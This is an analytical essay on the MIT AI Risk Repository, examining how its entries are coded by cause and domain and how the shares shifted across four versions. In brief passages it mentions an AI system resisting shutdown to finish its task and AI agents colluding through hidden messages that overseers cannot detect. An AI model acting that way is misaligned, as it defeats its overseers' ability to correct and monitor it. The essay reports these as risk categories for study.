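# How risks are distributed in the MIT AI Risk Repository

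## What the repository counts, and how

The AI Risk Repository is a public database of risks from artificial intelligence. MIT FutureTech, a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, launched it in August 2024 and maintains it with colleagues at the University of Queensland. Companies, governments and academics have published documents that classify AI risks. The team copies the categories from these documents and sorts them by cause and by type of harm, but does not identify risks itself. *The AI risk repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026), an article in the journal *Patterns*, describes the December 2025 edition, which holds 1,725 categories from 74 documents.

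Each source document is a framework, meaning a published text that proposes a classification of AI risks. Each category or subcategory that the team copies from a framework is an entry, which the team calls a "risk". The number of entries on a type of risk shows how often framework authors name it. The database has no information on how likely or severe any type of risk is.

The team built the repository because the literature on AI risk uses terms inconsistently. Project lead Peter Slattery and colleagues give the example of "privacy", which can refer to a model leaking sensitive training data or to freedom from government surveillance. Other authors use different names for the same problem. In the launch announcement from MIT CSAIL, the university's computer science and AI laboratory, Slattery worried that decision-makers would consult incomplete overviews and develop "collective blind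 spots".

### Search and exclusions

On 4 April 2024 the team searched Scopus, a database of academic literature, and seven preprint servers. They looked for English-language texts that combined a term for AI with a word such as "framework" or "taxonomy" and one of "risk", "harm" or "hazard". They also checked the works that qualifying texts cited and the works that cited them, and asked experts what was missing. Together, these steps produced 17,288 records.

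Two team members screened titles and abstracts with ASReview, a program that learns from the screeners' choices and puts the likeliest records first. One of their conditions for stopping was 50 irrelevant records in a row. The team screened 7,945 records and left the other 9,343 unread. Because of a bug, the first model missed one of four papers that the team already knew were relevant, but a second model listed it among its first two records. The team then read 91 documents in full and kept 43, of which 21 came from the database search, 13 from citations and 9 from experts.

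A document had to propose its own broad classification to qualify. The team excluded texts about one country, one industry or one AI tool, and texts that only discuss someone else's framework. It also excluded book chapters, theses, commentaries, and documents that describe the consequences of AI without specifying risks.

The team added two further rules after registering its protocol. One excludes documents about the sources of risk or about procedures for assessing it. The other excludes documents on a single category of risk, which matters to anyone reading the counts as a measure of attention. The team's own example is a detailed taxonomy of unfair algorithmic decisions, which would be excluded, so unfairness enters the database only through general frameworks that list it.

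It is hard to tell how strictly the team applies this rule. The project's preprint, *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024, revised 2025), lists two later additions that each fall in a single subdomain: a paper by Coghlan and Parker on harm to nonhuman animals, and a report by Hammond and colleagues on risks from AI agents that interact with each other.

Since the original search, the repository has grown through suggestions from framework authors, other experts and users of a public web form. Between May 2024 and March 2025 the team received 44 suggestions and accepted 22. From then until December 2025 it accepted 9 of 78. So 31 of the 74 frameworks are included because someone in touch with the project suggested them.

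### Four editions

| Version | Published | Frameworks | Total entries | Entries announced as new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | August 2024 | 43 | 777 | about 770 |
| 2 | December 2024 | 56 | over 1,000 | about 300 |
| 3 | April 2025 | 65 | 1,612 | about 600 |
| 4 | December 2025 | 74 | 1,725 | about 200 |

The total for Version 2 comes from the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Updates* (2024), and the announced additions come from the version history in its *Repository Update* (2025). The framework counts of 43, 13, 9 and 9 add up to the stated total of 74, but the announced entry counts add up to about 1,870, some 145 more than the 1,725 in the *Patterns* article.

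Most of the gap arose in the last two updates. The total rose by 113 between Versions 3 and 4, although the announcement reported about 200 additions. If Version 2 held roughly 1,077 entries, Version 3 added about 535, not the announced 600. The figures are published without an explanation for the difference. The team may have announced categories as first extracted and later merged or dropped some, but that is a guess. The totals in the preprint and the article are safer to use because the published percentages are based on them.

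### The two taxonomies

Some frameworks classify risks by how they arise and others by the harm they do. The team could not fit both kinds into one scheme, so it built two. It started each from an existing framework, then repeatedly coded a sample of entries and changed the categories where entries did not fit, until the scheme was stable. Slattery and colleagues concede that the starting framework creates a particular "lens" on what follows.

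The Causal Taxonomy descends from Roman Yampolskiy's *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous Artificial Intelligence* (2016). Yampolskiy crossed two moments, before and after deployment, with four ways in which an AI might become dangerous: on purpose, by mistake, through its environment, or independently. That makes eight pathways. The coders found "cause" too broad to apply, since it seemed to contain intention and timing already, and they ended up with three separate factors:

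- Entity is the human or the AI system whose decision or action causes the risk.
- Intent is intentional if the risk is an expected outcome of pursuing a goal, and unintentional if it is an unexpected one.
- Timing is pre-deployment or post-deployment. The team took deployment to mean that end users, and not just developers, are using the product.

Each factor also has a third level, "Other", for entries that fit neither of the main two.

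The Domain Taxonomy started from *Taxonomy of Risks posed by Language Models* (2022), by Laura Weidinger and colleagues at DeepMind, which is among the most cited frameworks in the collection. Its six areas became the first six domains, with some renaming. Many entries did not fit these areas, chiefly those about failures and safety problems of AI systems, security vulnerabilities, and competition between developers or weak governance. The team added a seventh domain for system safety and failures, and new subdomains elsewhere for the rest. Domain 7 therefore covers both misaligned goals and ordinary unreliability.

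| Domain | Subdomains (names shortened) |
|---|---|
| 1 Discrimination and toxicity | 1.1 unfair discrimination; 1.2 toxic content; 1.3 worse performance for some groups |
| 2 Privacy and security | 2.1 loss of privacy; 2.2 security flaws in AI systems and attacks on them |
| 3 Misinformation | 3.1 false information; 3.2 damage to the information ecosystem and to a shared sense of reality |
| 4 Malicious actors and misuse | 4.1 large-scale disinformation and surveillance; 4.2 cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm; 4.3 fraud and manipulation of individuals |
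| 5 Human-computer interaction | 5.1 overreliance on AI; 5.2 loss of human autonomy |
| 6 Socioeconomic and environmental harm | 6.1 concentration of power and benefits; 6.2 inequality and worse jobs; 6.3 devaluation of human work; 6.4 races between developers or states; 6.5 weak governance; 6.6 damage to the environment |
| 7 AI system safety, failures and limitations | 7.1 AI goals that conflict with human ones; 7.2 dangerous capabilities; 7.3 incapable or unreliable systems; 7.4 opaque systems; 7.5 AI welfare and rights; 7.6 multi-agent risks |

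Versions 1 and 2 had 23 subdomains. The team added subdomain 7.6, on multi-agent risks, in April 2025. The project's home page, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, has the numbers 4.2 and 4.3 swapped, which matters to anyone filtering the data by number.

### How an entry gets its codes

Coders classify each risk by the wording of its entry. One entry concerns an AI system that might infringe people's privacy when it gathers data about them, handles the data or draws conclusions from them. Slattery and colleagues code its Intent as Other in their preprint, because the infringement may be deliberate or accidental. Most of the remaining codes follow from the definitions. Entity is AI because the system does the infringing. The domain is privacy and security, and the subdomain is 2.1, which covers obtaining, leaking and correctly inferring sensitive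 information. Timing is less certain. The entry doesn't mention a stage, which suggests Other, but a coder might reasonably think that only a system in use draws conclusions about people, and choose post-deployment.

The team acknowledges that coding entries by their wording can miss what an author meant. An author who writes that "the model generates" biased output may well hold its developers responsible, but the entry is still coded as AI.

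The two taxonomies also have different rules for an entry that fits more than one category. The Causal Taxonomy codes an entry as Other if it covers several levels of a factor, such as both pre-deployment and post-deployment, or if the level is unstated or ambiguous in its source. The code therefore doesn't distinguish risks that span several levels from risks with no specified level. For Entity, the definition of Other in the *Patterns* article explicitly includes risks that arise from the interaction of humans and AI, but the definition in the preprint does not.

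The Domain Taxonomy has no "Other" category. Coders assign an entry that touches several domains to the single most relevant one. An entry on AI-generated disinformation could go under misinformation or malicious actors, but it counts toward only one of them. Slattery and colleagues stress that the domains overlap, but each domain's share of entries cannot show the overlap.

Each of these choices rests on one person's judgement. For Version 1, one reviewer extracted an entry and another coded it. Since Version 2, according to the MIT AI Risk Repository, a single author has done both and referred doubtful cases to the rest of the team. The team reports that reviewers agreed on 21 of 23 records in one calibration round on which documents to include, but it has no such figure for the codes. Slattery and colleagues write that they have not tested whether independent users could apply the taxonomies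 reliably, so small differences between categories may come from a coder's habits.

### Two measures and their denominators

A category's share of entries is its number of entries divided by the number of entries the team managed to code. Its share of frameworks is the number of frameworks with at least one entry in the category, divided by the total number of frameworks.

| | Version 3 | Version 4 |
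|---|---|---|
| All entries | 1,612 | 1,725 |
| Coded by cause | 1,390 | 1,480 |
| Coded by domain | 1,409 | 1,506 |

One percentage point in the domain shares of Version 3 is thus about 14 entries.

The headline total of 1,725 risks in Version 4 includes entries without codes. In that version, 245 entries have no causal codes. The team found too little information in 136 of them. Another 87 are still counted although the team decided that they did not meet its definition of risk, which is roughly the possibility of something unfortunate happening through the development or deployment of AI. A heading such as "governance - regulation" does not meet that definition if nothing explains how regulation would be a risk. The remaining 22 may have been worded too broadly, a reason that Slattery and colleagues mention without giving a number.

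Version 3 covers 65 documents, but its shares of frameworks by domain are out of 63 because two documents had no entries the team could code. Each framework therefore accounts for about 1.6 percentage points. The preprint's discussion of causes states a denominator of 65, but its percentages are not always consistent, and it gives 55 of 65 as 83% and shortly afterwards as 85%. Version 4 covers 74 documents, including the same two. Excluding them leaves 72 and changes each share by less than three percentage points.

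The two measures can rank risks differently. In Version 3, toxic content made up twice as large a share of entries as environmental harm, but more frameworks had an entry on environmental harm.

### Why entries are not distinct risks

The *Patterns* article by Slattery and colleagues refers to 1,725 "distinct risks", and *MIT living AI Risk Repository*, by the law firm Burges Salmon, describes Version 3 as 1,612 "unique risk entries". These totals count spreadsheet rows, not separate risks. The same risk can appear in many rows because the team keeps each framework's categories as it finds them, including those that other frameworks share. For example, about 37 of the 63 usable frameworks in Version 3 have at least one entry on compromised privacy, and each of those entries adds to the total.

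Some of the repetition comes from the same people producing more than one framework. Weidinger's team appears three times, with frameworks from 2021, 2022 and 2023. The preprint's coverage table shows the first two covering the same 13 of 24 subdomains. Wirtz and colleagues appear twice, as do Hendrycks and colleagues. The repository also includes both the interim and full editions of the international AI safety report led by Yoshua Bengio, and versions 0.5 and 1.0 of a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons. These five groups account for 11 of the 65 frameworks. Counting them all is defensible as a measure of how much people publish about a risk, but it overstates the number of independent judgements.

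A framework with a longer list also adds more entries to the repository, because the team extracts both categories and the subcategories beneath them. Weidinger's 2022 framework has six areas and 20 subcategories. Three of the subcategories concern private information, which a model may leak, infer, or obtain by gaining a user's trust. Another author might cover all three in a single category called "privacy risks".

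The longest framework, a taxonomy that Zeng and colleagues drew from government regulations and company policies, has more than 300 categories. The December 2024 update added this taxonomy and twelve other frameworks but, by the team's own account, only about 300 new entries, so the team can hardly have entered every category at that point. Such differences affect the average number of entries per framework, which was 18 in Version 1, roughly 59 for the nine frameworks new in Version 3, and about 13 for the nine new in Version 4. Shares of entries therefore give more weight to the topics that the longest lists subdivide. Shares of frameworks avoid that problem because each document counts once, however long its list, but they still count Weidinger's team three times.

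## Shares by cause: who, whether intended, and when

In the December 2025 edition, 42% of coded entries attribute the risk to an AI system and 38% to people. Intended and unintended outcomes each account for 35% of entries. Timing is far less even: 62% of entries place the risk after deployment and 13% before it. These figures come from Slattery and colleagues' *Patterns* article, and the table compares them with those for Versions 1 and 3.

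| | Version 1 | Version 3 | Version 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entries coded by cause | about 668 | 1,390 | 1,480 |
| **Entity:** human | 34% | 39% | 38% |
| AI | 51% | 41% | 42% |
| Other | 15% | 20% | 21% |
| **Intent:** intentional | 35% | 34% | 35% |
| unintentional | 37% | 35% | 35% |
| Other | 27% | about 31% | about 30% |
| **Timing:** pre-deployment | 10% | 13% | 13% |
| post-deployment | 65% | 62% | 62% |
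| Other | 24% | about 25% | 25% |

The shares marked "about" are remainders, and rounding makes some columns add up to 99% or 101%. The *Patterns* article also gives the human share as 37% in one passage.

### Three hard cases

The Entity shares partly measure how authors phrase their descriptions of risk. Suppose a bank's model wrongly rejects loan applications from one ethnic group because its training data were poor. The preprint by Slattery and colleagues lists choosing poor training data among the human causes of risk, so if a framework's author writes that developers train models on unrepresentative data, the entry is coded as human, and probably as pre-deployment. If another author describes the same failure by writing that the model makes discriminatory decisions, the entry is coded as AI, and probably as post-deployment. In Version 3, 71% of entries on unfair discrimination have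 AI as the cause and only 15% have humans, although the preprint's description of this subdomain starts with the people who program the systems and supply the data.

The timing of risks from energy use is hard to code because AI systems use energy both before and after release. Training a model can take days or weeks of heavy electricity use, and the data centres that run the finished model need power and cooling for as long as it is in service. An entry about AI's high energy consumption in general covers both stages, so its Timing code is Other, while an entry about emissions from training is coded as pre-deployment. The cause is also hard to code. AI is listed as the cause in 48% of the entries on environmental harm and people in 31%, though people decide to build the data centres.

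The third case is a flaw in the toolchain, meaning the libraries and other software developers use to build a model. According to one entry, the toolchain of large language models is complex and could expose them to threats. Somebody wrote the flawed library, a developer chose to use it, and an attacker may exploit it, but the entry doesn't identify any of them as the cause. Slattery and colleagues use this entry as their example of Other under Entity.

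### Why "Other" is so large

About a fifth of entries are coded "Other" for Entity, a quarter for Timing and nearly a third for Intent. Many frameworks are lists of hazards or harms, which can name a harm without explaining how it comes about. The clearest example is toxic content, where 55% of entries in Version 3 have AI as the cause and Other as the intent, presumably because a category such as "hate speech" describes an output but not the reason for it. This subdomain accounts for roughly a sixth of all entries with unclear intent.

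Some entries are hard to code because the risk involves both people and AI. For example, people lose autonomy when they hand decisions to AI systems and the systems then make those decisions, and 46% of the entries on loss of autonomy are coded Other for Entity. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge in the *Patterns* article that many risks come from such interactions, but that existing taxonomies rarely theorise them explicitly. Since Other also covers entries that don't specify an entity, the 21% of entries coded Other for Entity is not the share of risks that people and AI cause together.

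The published 21% share for Other under Entity in Version 4 also understates how often authors are vague. It would rise to about 28% if the 136 entries with too little information to code were counted as Other.

### Combinations, and the domains behind them

With three levels for each of three factors, an entry can have any of 27 combinations of codes. Two of them account for a third of Version 3:

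- Human, intentional and post-deployment, at 18%. A criminal who uses a chatbot to run a scam belongs here.
- AI, unintentional and post-deployment, at 15%. A chatbot that gives a user false medical information belongs here.

No other combination exceeds 9%. If the three factors were unrelated, the overall shares would imply about 8% for the first combination and 9% for the second. The frameworks thus tend to describe either a person misusing a working system or a system going wrong by itself. The order was reversed in Version 1, where AI accidents made up 18% and deliberate human acts 17%.

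Overall, humans and AI account for nearly equal shares of the risks, but their shares differ widely between subdomains. The next table gives Version 3 figures for ten of the 24 subdomains. Most of its Entity shares are sums of rounded percentages.

| Subdomain | Human | AI | Other | Commonest pairing of Entity and Intent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1 False information | 2% | 90% | 7% | AI, unintentional (66%) |
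| 1.2 Toxic content | 12% | 82% | 8% | AI, Other (55%) |
| 7.1 AI goals that conflict with human ones | 8% | 73% | 18% | AI, intentional (49%) |
| 1.1 Unfair discrimination | 15% | 71% | 15% | AI, unintentional (64%) |
| 2.1 Loss of privacy | 27% | 58% | 16% | AI, unintentional (39%) |
| 6.6 Environmental harm | 31% | 48% | 19% | AI, unintentional (40%) |
| 5.2 Loss of human autonomy | 29% | 26% | 46% | Other, Other (32%) |
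| 6.1 Concentration of power | 72% | 4% | 23% | Human, intentional (38%) |
| 2.2 Security flaws and attacks | 77% | 6% | 16% | Human, intentional (67%) |
| 4.3 Fraud and manipulation | 79% | 5% | 15% | Human, intentional (75%) |

Some of this is true almost by definition. The team defines false information as something AI systems spread inadvertently and puts deliberate disinformation under malicious actors, so we would expect people to cause few of the false information risks and many of the disinformation risks.

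"Intentional" has an unusual meaning here, because the goal in the definition of Intent can be the AI system's own. A system that resists shutdown to finish its task counts as acting intentionally, even if its developers never wanted that. This is why half of the entries in the row on conflicting goals are intentional, nearly all with AI as the Entity. Weighting each subdomain by its size suggests that about 22% of all entries in Version 3 describe intentional human acts and about 10% describe intentional acts by AI. The 34% for intentional risks is therefore well above the share for deliberate human misuse.

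In the preprint, 73% of entries on security attacks and 69% of those on dangerous capabilities are intentional. Slattery and colleagues take both figures as a sign of concern about people purposefully manipulating AI. That interpretation fits the security entries, but Slattery and colleagues seem to overlook that AI is the actor in almost all the intentional entries on dangerous capabilities. Only 2% of entries in that subdomain are coded as both human and intentional.

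The *Patterns* article suggests that regulators might address human-caused risks through training requirements and AI-caused risks through technical standards. But more than half of the human-caused entries in Version 3 describe intentional acts, many of them by fraudsters and attackers, whom training would do little to stop. Technical standards, meanwhile, work only if developers follow them. The preprint handles this better, stating that mitigating many risks presented as being about AI requires a human to do something differently.

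### Why the AI share fell

In the first edition of the preprint, Slattery and colleagues concluded that authors tend to attribute AI risks to AI rather than to humans. By Version 3, eight months later, AI's share had dropped from 51% to 41%, and they concluded instead that authors attribute risks to AI and humans about equally.

Among entries coded by cause, the share with AI as the Entity fell from 51% in Version 1 (about 341 of 668) to 41% in Version 3 (about 570 of 1,390). If the team left the old codes unchanged, AI was the Entity in only about 229 of the 722 added entries, or 32%. Rounding in the published shares means the figure could be anywhere from 30% to 33%. The same calculation gives about 44% for humans and 25% for Other.

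The assumption about old codes looks reasonable, at least where it can be checked. In the small subdomain on worse performance for some groups, the published percentages fit 13 entries in Version 1 and 16 in Version 3. In both versions, nine of them would be unintentional and caused by AI, as expected if the team had added three entries and changed none.

The added frameworks' different mix of topics explains little of the fall. Applying Version 1's attributions within each subdomain to Version 3's subdomain sizes leaves the AI share at about 51%. (Multi-agent risks had no subdomain in Version 1, so the calculation uses their Version 3 attribution.) Misuse such as fraud, which is usually attributed to people, grew as a share of entries, but growth in toxic content, usually attributed to AI, roughly offset the effect.

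What changed was the attribution within subdomains:

| Entries coded as | Version 1 | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Environmental harm: AI, unintentional | 73% | 40% |
| Unreliable systems: AI, any intent | 81% | 66% |
| Unfair discrimination: AI, unintentional | 78% | 64% |
| False information: AI, unintentional | 69% | 66% |
| AI goals that conflict with human ones: AI, intentional | 43% | 49% |

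This reweighting is rough because it uses rounded percentages. With Version 3's own attributions, it gives an AI share of 45% rather than the published 41%, so it accounts for only about six of the ten points, though all six come from attribution.

The drop is not good evidence that experts in general changed their minds about who is to blame, because the old entries are still in the database and the new ones come from 22 other frameworks. Nine of these frameworks, added in Version 3, supplied roughly 535 of the 835 new entries, so the wording of a few long documents could have changed the overall share. The repository's update notes give no shares by cause for Version 2, so it is hard to tell when the drop happened.

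The AI share has barely changed since then. Version 4 added only 90 coded entries, and because the shares are rounded, AI could be the cause in anywhere from 41% to 73% of them.

### Do few pre-deployment entries mean neglect?

Nearly five times as many entries place a risk after deployment as before it. In the *Patterns* article, Slattery and colleagues first caution that the right balance depends on how frequent and severe the risks are, which their review did not examine, but add that a heavy focus on deployed systems could lead people to overlook threats from development. Later they go further and offer researchers the finding that human-caused pre-deployment risks get "minimal attention" as a guide to priorities.

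The Timing code is weak evidence for that. Coders record when an author presents the risk as occurring, which may be long after someone could have prevented it. The loan applicant is harmed when the bank's model is in use, but the time to fix the data was before release. The same is true of much of the system safety domain. The team's definition of conflicting goals mentions flaws that people introduce during design and development, and its description of unreliable systems includes design oversights and undetected bugs. A framework could be mostly about such failures, and coders could still mark most of its entries as post-deployment.

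The 13% is also a minimum, because an entry that covers both stages is coded as Other. If every Other entry at least partly concerned development, the share would be 38%. The true figure is probably in between, since many Other entries don't mention a stage. As the team points out, developers now often retrain and update models already in use, which makes "before deployment" hard to define.

About an eighth of all pre-deployment entries concern regulation and oversight that fail to keep pace, rather than building AI. They belong to the weak governance subdomain, the only one in Version 3 where pre-deployment is the most common timing, at 41% of its entries.

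The argument that pre-deployment risks are neglected is stronger for harms that occur during development, such as a model doing damage in testing or someone deliberately building a dangerous system. In these cases the mistake and the harm happen close together, so the timing code can be read literally. Slattery and colleagues cite growing concern about people who might create dangerous or unethical AI, and observe that relatively few of the documents discuss pre-deployment risks from humans.

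## Shares by domain, and how they moved as frameworks were added

AI system safety is the largest of the seven domains, with about a quarter of all entries, and misinformation is the smallest, with about one in 25. The table, taken from the preprint by Slattery and colleagues, gives both measures for Versions 1 and 3.

| Domain | Entries, Version 1 | Entries, Version 3 | Frameworks, Version 1 | Frameworks, Version 3 |
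|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Discrimination and toxicity | 16% | 15% | 71% | 70% |
| 2 Privacy and security | 14% | 12% | 68% | 68% |
| 3 Misinformation | 7% | 4% | 44% | 46% |
| 4 Malicious actors and misuse | 14% | 16% | 68% | 71% |
| 5 Human-computer interaction | 8% | 7% | 41% | 49% |
| 6 Socioeconomic and environmental harm | 18% | 19% | 73% | 76% |
| 7 AI system safety, failures and limitations | 24% | 26% | 76% | 75% |

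For Version 4, the main text of the *Patterns* article by Slattery and colleagues reports that AI system safety and socioeconomic harm each appear in over 75% of frameworks, but it gives no figures for the other five domains. The current shares of entries must be close to those of Version 3, because the December 2025 update added only 97 entries with a domain code to the existing 1,409. A domain's share of the new entries would have to differ from its share of the old ones by about 15 percentage points to move its overall share by one point. Misinformation, for example, would rise from 4% to 5% only if a fifth of the new entries were about it.

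The number of entries doubled between Versions 1 and 3, but no domain's share of entries changed by more than three percentage points. The share of frameworks that cover human-computer interaction rose from 41% to 49%, the largest rise of any domain, while the domain's share of entries fell from 8% to 7%. Fourteen of the 22 added frameworks cover it, but with only about three entries each.

### The subdomains

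| Subdomain | Entries, Version 1 | Entries, Version 3 | Frameworks, Version 1 | Frameworks, Version 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 Unfair discrimination | 8% | 6% | 63% | 63% |
| 1.2 Toxic content | 6% | 8% | 34% | 33% |
| 1.3 Worse performance for some groups | 2% | 1% | 20% | 17% |
| 2.1 Loss of privacy | 7% | 5% | 61% | 59% |
| 2.2 Security flaws and attacks | 7% | 7% | 32% | 37% |
| 3.1 False information | 5% | 3% | 39% | 37% |
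| 3.2 Damage to the information ecosystem | 1% | 1% | 12% | 16% |
| 4.1 Large-scale disinformation and surveillance | 5% | 6% | 41% | 51% |
| 4.2 Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 5% | 5% | 54% | 57% |
| 4.3 Fraud and manipulation | 4% | 5% | 34% | 40% |
| 5.1 Overreliance | 5% | 4% | 24% | 32% |
| 5.2 Loss of human autonomy | 4% | 3% | 27% | 33% |
| 6.1 Concentration of power | 4% | 4% | 37% | 41% |
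| 6.2 Inequality and worse jobs | 4% | 3% | 34% | 41% |
| 6.3 Devaluation of human work | 3% | 2% | 32% | 35% |
| 6.4 Races between developers or states | 1% | 1% | 12% | 21% |
| 6.5 Weak governance | 4% | 4% | 32% | 30% |
| 6.6 Environmental harm | 2% | 4% | 32% | 38% |
| 7.1 AI goals that conflict with human ones | 8% | 7% | 46% | 48% |
| 7.2 Dangerous capabilities | 4% | 4% | 20% | 25% |
| 7.3 Incapable or unreliable systems | 9% | 9% | 59% | 56% |
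| 7.4 Opaque systems | 3% | 3% | 27% | 33% |
| 7.5 AI welfare and rights | <1% | <1% | 2% | 3% |
| 7.6 Multi-agent risks | n/a | 3% | n/a | 5% |

Unreliable systems are the largest subdomain in both Version 1 and Version 3, at 9% of entries. In Version 1, unfair discrimination and conflicting goals came next with 8% each. By Version 3, toxic content was second, ahead of conflicting goals and security flaws. However, unfair discrimination appears in the most frameworks (63%), followed by loss of privacy and then by cyberattacks and weapons.

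As frameworks were added, most subdomains appeared in a larger share of them, partly because the newer frameworks are broader. The broadest framework in Version 1 covered 16 of the 23 subdomains. The preprint gives a maximum of 19 out of 24 for Version 3, but its totals omit the multi-agent risks column. With that column included, a framework by Gipiškis and colleagues covers 20, the same maximum that the *Patterns* article gives for Version 4. The apparent rise from 19 to 20 may therefore only be a correction.

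### Long lists and short ones

Toxic content accounts for more entries than unfair discrimination (8% against 6%), although about half as many frameworks mention it (33% against 63%). Roughly 113 entries on toxic content come from 21 frameworks, or about five per framework, while roughly 85 entries on unfair discrimination come from 40 frameworks, or about two per framework.

The gap opened after Version 1. That version had about 680 entries with a domain code, assuming the team coded the same 87% of entries as in Version 3. On this estimate, the 14 frameworks that covered toxic content in Version 1 averaged about three entries on it, and the seven added later averaged about ten. Frameworks that covered unfair discrimination averaged about two entries on it throughout. Unfair discrimination's share of entries fell from 8% to 6% because other lists got longer, while its share of frameworks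 did not change.

Toxic content is easy to subdivide. The preprint's description of it covers hate, extremism, violence, unlawful activity, hazardous advice, profanity, pornography and child sexual abuse imagery. A safety benchmark or a company's usage policy may well have a separate heading for each, since each needs its own test or rule. Unfair discrimination often gets a single heading, even in documents that treat it as a serious risk.

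The seven later frameworks with entries on toxic content include version 1.0 of the MLCommons benchmark and the taxonomy by Zeng and colleagues. The Zeng taxonomy may well have contributed the most, because its 300 or more categories fall into only 11 subdomains in the preprint's coverage table. If the team extracted them all, they would average at least 27 entries per subdomain. The published percentages don't show how many entries the taxonomy supplied.

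Environmental harm also doubled its share, from 2% to 4%. By the same estimate, it had between 10 and 17 entries in Version 1, and the percentages in the preprint's breakdown by cause are consistent with 52 entries in Version 3. Some of the new entries are about animals rather than the energy that data centres use. All the entries from Coghlan and Parker's paper on nonhuman animals are in this subdomain. According to the repository's summary, the paper classifies intentional harms to animals, unintentional harms, and benefits that animals miss out on.

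### Multi-agent risks

Multi-agent risks, the subdomain that the team added in Version 3, are the most extreme case of entries coming from a few frameworks with long lists. These risks can occur even if each AI system is safe by itself. They make up 3% of entries but appear in only 5% of frameworks. The breakdown by cause is consistent with 46 entries, and the coverage table shows three frameworks, for an average of about 15 entries each. By comparison, races between developers or states have about 19 entries from 13 frameworks.

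Two of the three frameworks, by Gipiškis and colleagues and by Uuk and colleagues, are broad surveys that also cover 19 and 17 other subdomains. The third, *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) by Hammond and colleagues, covers nothing else and is presumably the main source of the entries. It distinguishes three ways in which groups of AI agents can fail:

- Miscoordination is a failure to cooperate despite a shared goal. In one example, driving models had learned either American or Indian conventions for yielding to emergency vehicles. Together they blocked the road in 77.5% of scenarios, though all of them were trying to clear it.
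- Conflict arises between agents whose goals differ, for instance over shared resources or in a military standoff.
- Collusion is cooperation that people don't want, such as agents fixing prices or exchanging hidden messages that their overseers can't detect.

Hammond and colleagues add seven factors that make these failures more likely, including unequal information between agents, small changes that cascade through a network, and an inability to make credible commitments.

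Multi-agent entries account for all of the growth in the AI safety domain's share since Version 1. The domain's 26% share in Version 3 is about 366 entries. Without the 46 entries on multi-agent risks, it would have about 320 of the remaining 1,363, or 23.5%, compared with 24% in Version 1. Because the published share is rounded, the 23.5% could be anywhere from 23% to 24%, so the rest of the domain grew no faster than the database. The three frameworks that supplied the multi-agent entries were all added in Version 3, so the team did not create the subdomain by moving older entries into it.

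The repository includes Hammond and colleagues' report despite its rule against single-category frameworks. This can be defended because collusion, conflict and security failures are different problems that share a setting more than a type of harm. But much the same is true of unfair decisions in hiring, lending and policing, and the team would exclude a taxonomy of those. If the team included one with 40 categories, unfair discrimination would rise from 6% of entries to about 9%, the same share as unreliable systems.

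### Did misinformation shrink?

Misinformation lost a larger fraction of its share than any other domain, falling from 7% of entries to 4%, but its number of entries grew. In Version 1, 7% of the roughly 680 coded entries was between 44 and 51, allowing for rounding, and it would have been at most 58 even if the team had coded all 777 entries. The Version 3 breakdown by cause is consistent with 59 entries, with 41 on false information and 18 on damage to the information ecosystem.

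The number of misinformation entries grew by roughly a quarter while the total number of coded entries doubled. Of the about 730 coded entries the team added between the two editions, only 8 to 15 concern misinformation. They are spread across 11 of the 22 added frameworks, about one each, so the domain's share of frameworks rose slightly, from 44% to 46%, while its share of entries fell.

The misinformation count is low partly because the coding rules place deliberate disinformation under malicious actors. Zeng and colleagues' long taxonomy, for example, has entries in all three subdomains of that domain but none under misinformation. A count of all false content would therefore also include subdomain 4.1, which covers large-scale disinformation along with surveillance. The combined share fell less steeply, from about 12% to about 10%.

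### The nine frameworks of December 2025

The frameworks added in Version 4 are more specialised than most of the earlier ones. The MIT AI Risk Repository's update describes each of them.

Two of the nine frameworks are based on incidents that have already happened. Li and colleagues (2025) classify 499 publicly reported incidents with generative AI by the harm done, how it came about and who suffered it. Stanley and Lettie (2024), in a report for the research organisation MITRE, similarly classify 135 incidents involving chatbots and link the risks to mitigations.

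Two other frameworks cover AI that acts outside a chat window. Perlo and colleagues (2025) classify the risks of embodied AI, meaning robots and other systems that act in the physical world, as informational, economic, social or physical. Tang and colleagues (2024) consider AI agents that run scientific experiments. They classify the risks by the user's intent, the scientific field and the effect on the surroundings, including human health and the natural environment.

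Catastrophic or large-scale risk is the focus of three more:

- Chin (2025) describes catastrophic risks by seven attributes, such as intent and reach, and models the pathways by which six of them could unfold. The six range from chemical and biological weapons to a gradual loss of control.
- A British government discussion paper (2023), written for that year's AI Safety Summit, covers the capabilities and risks of the most advanced models.
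- The Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI (2025) divide risks into misuse, loss of control, accidents and systemic risks, as one stage of a procedure for managing them.

The remaining two are about large language models. Anwar and colleagues (2024) describe 18 unsolved problems in making these models safe and pose more than 200 research questions. Wang and colleagues (2024) distinguish risks inherent in a model, such as leaking private data, from malicious use, and match both to countermeasures at different stages of a model's life.

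The effect of the nine added frameworks is easier to trace in the shares of frameworks than in the entries. AI system safety now appears in more than 75% of frameworks, up from 47 of the 63 usable ones in Version 3, so at least eight of the nine must have an entry on it. By the same reasoning, at least seven must have an entry on socioeconomic and environmental harm. Multi-agent risks rose from three frameworks (5%) to five (7%). One of those two additions is probably the framework by Anwar and colleagues, since its list includes safety failures among multiple agents. The average framework still covers 8 of the 24 subdomains.

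### New literature or new selection?

A domain's share can change between versions because authors have begun to write about different risks or because the team has added a different kind of document. The dates of the added frameworks make the first explanation doubtful as a general rule. Six of the 13 added in Version 2 date from 2018 to 2023, so they already existed when the team ran its search in April 2024. Five of the nine added in Version 4 date from 2023 or 2024.

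The next table sorts the 63 usable frameworks in Version 3 by year of publication, which gives a better idea of what authors were writing about at the time. It shows three domains and uses the preprint's record of which subdomains each framework covers.

| Published | Frameworks | With misinformation | With human-computer interaction | With AI system safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016–2022 | 16 | 31% | 56% | 81% |
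| 2023 | 24 | 46% | 38% | 75% |
| 2024–2025 | 23 | 57% | 57% | 70% |

A growing proportion of frameworks cover misinformation, even though its share of entries fell by nearly half between editions. AI system safety's share of entries rose, but a slightly smaller proportion of recent frameworks cover it. Human-computer interaction has no steady trend by date, so its eight-point gain between Versions 1 and 3 probably reflects which frameworks the team added more than a change in authors' interests.

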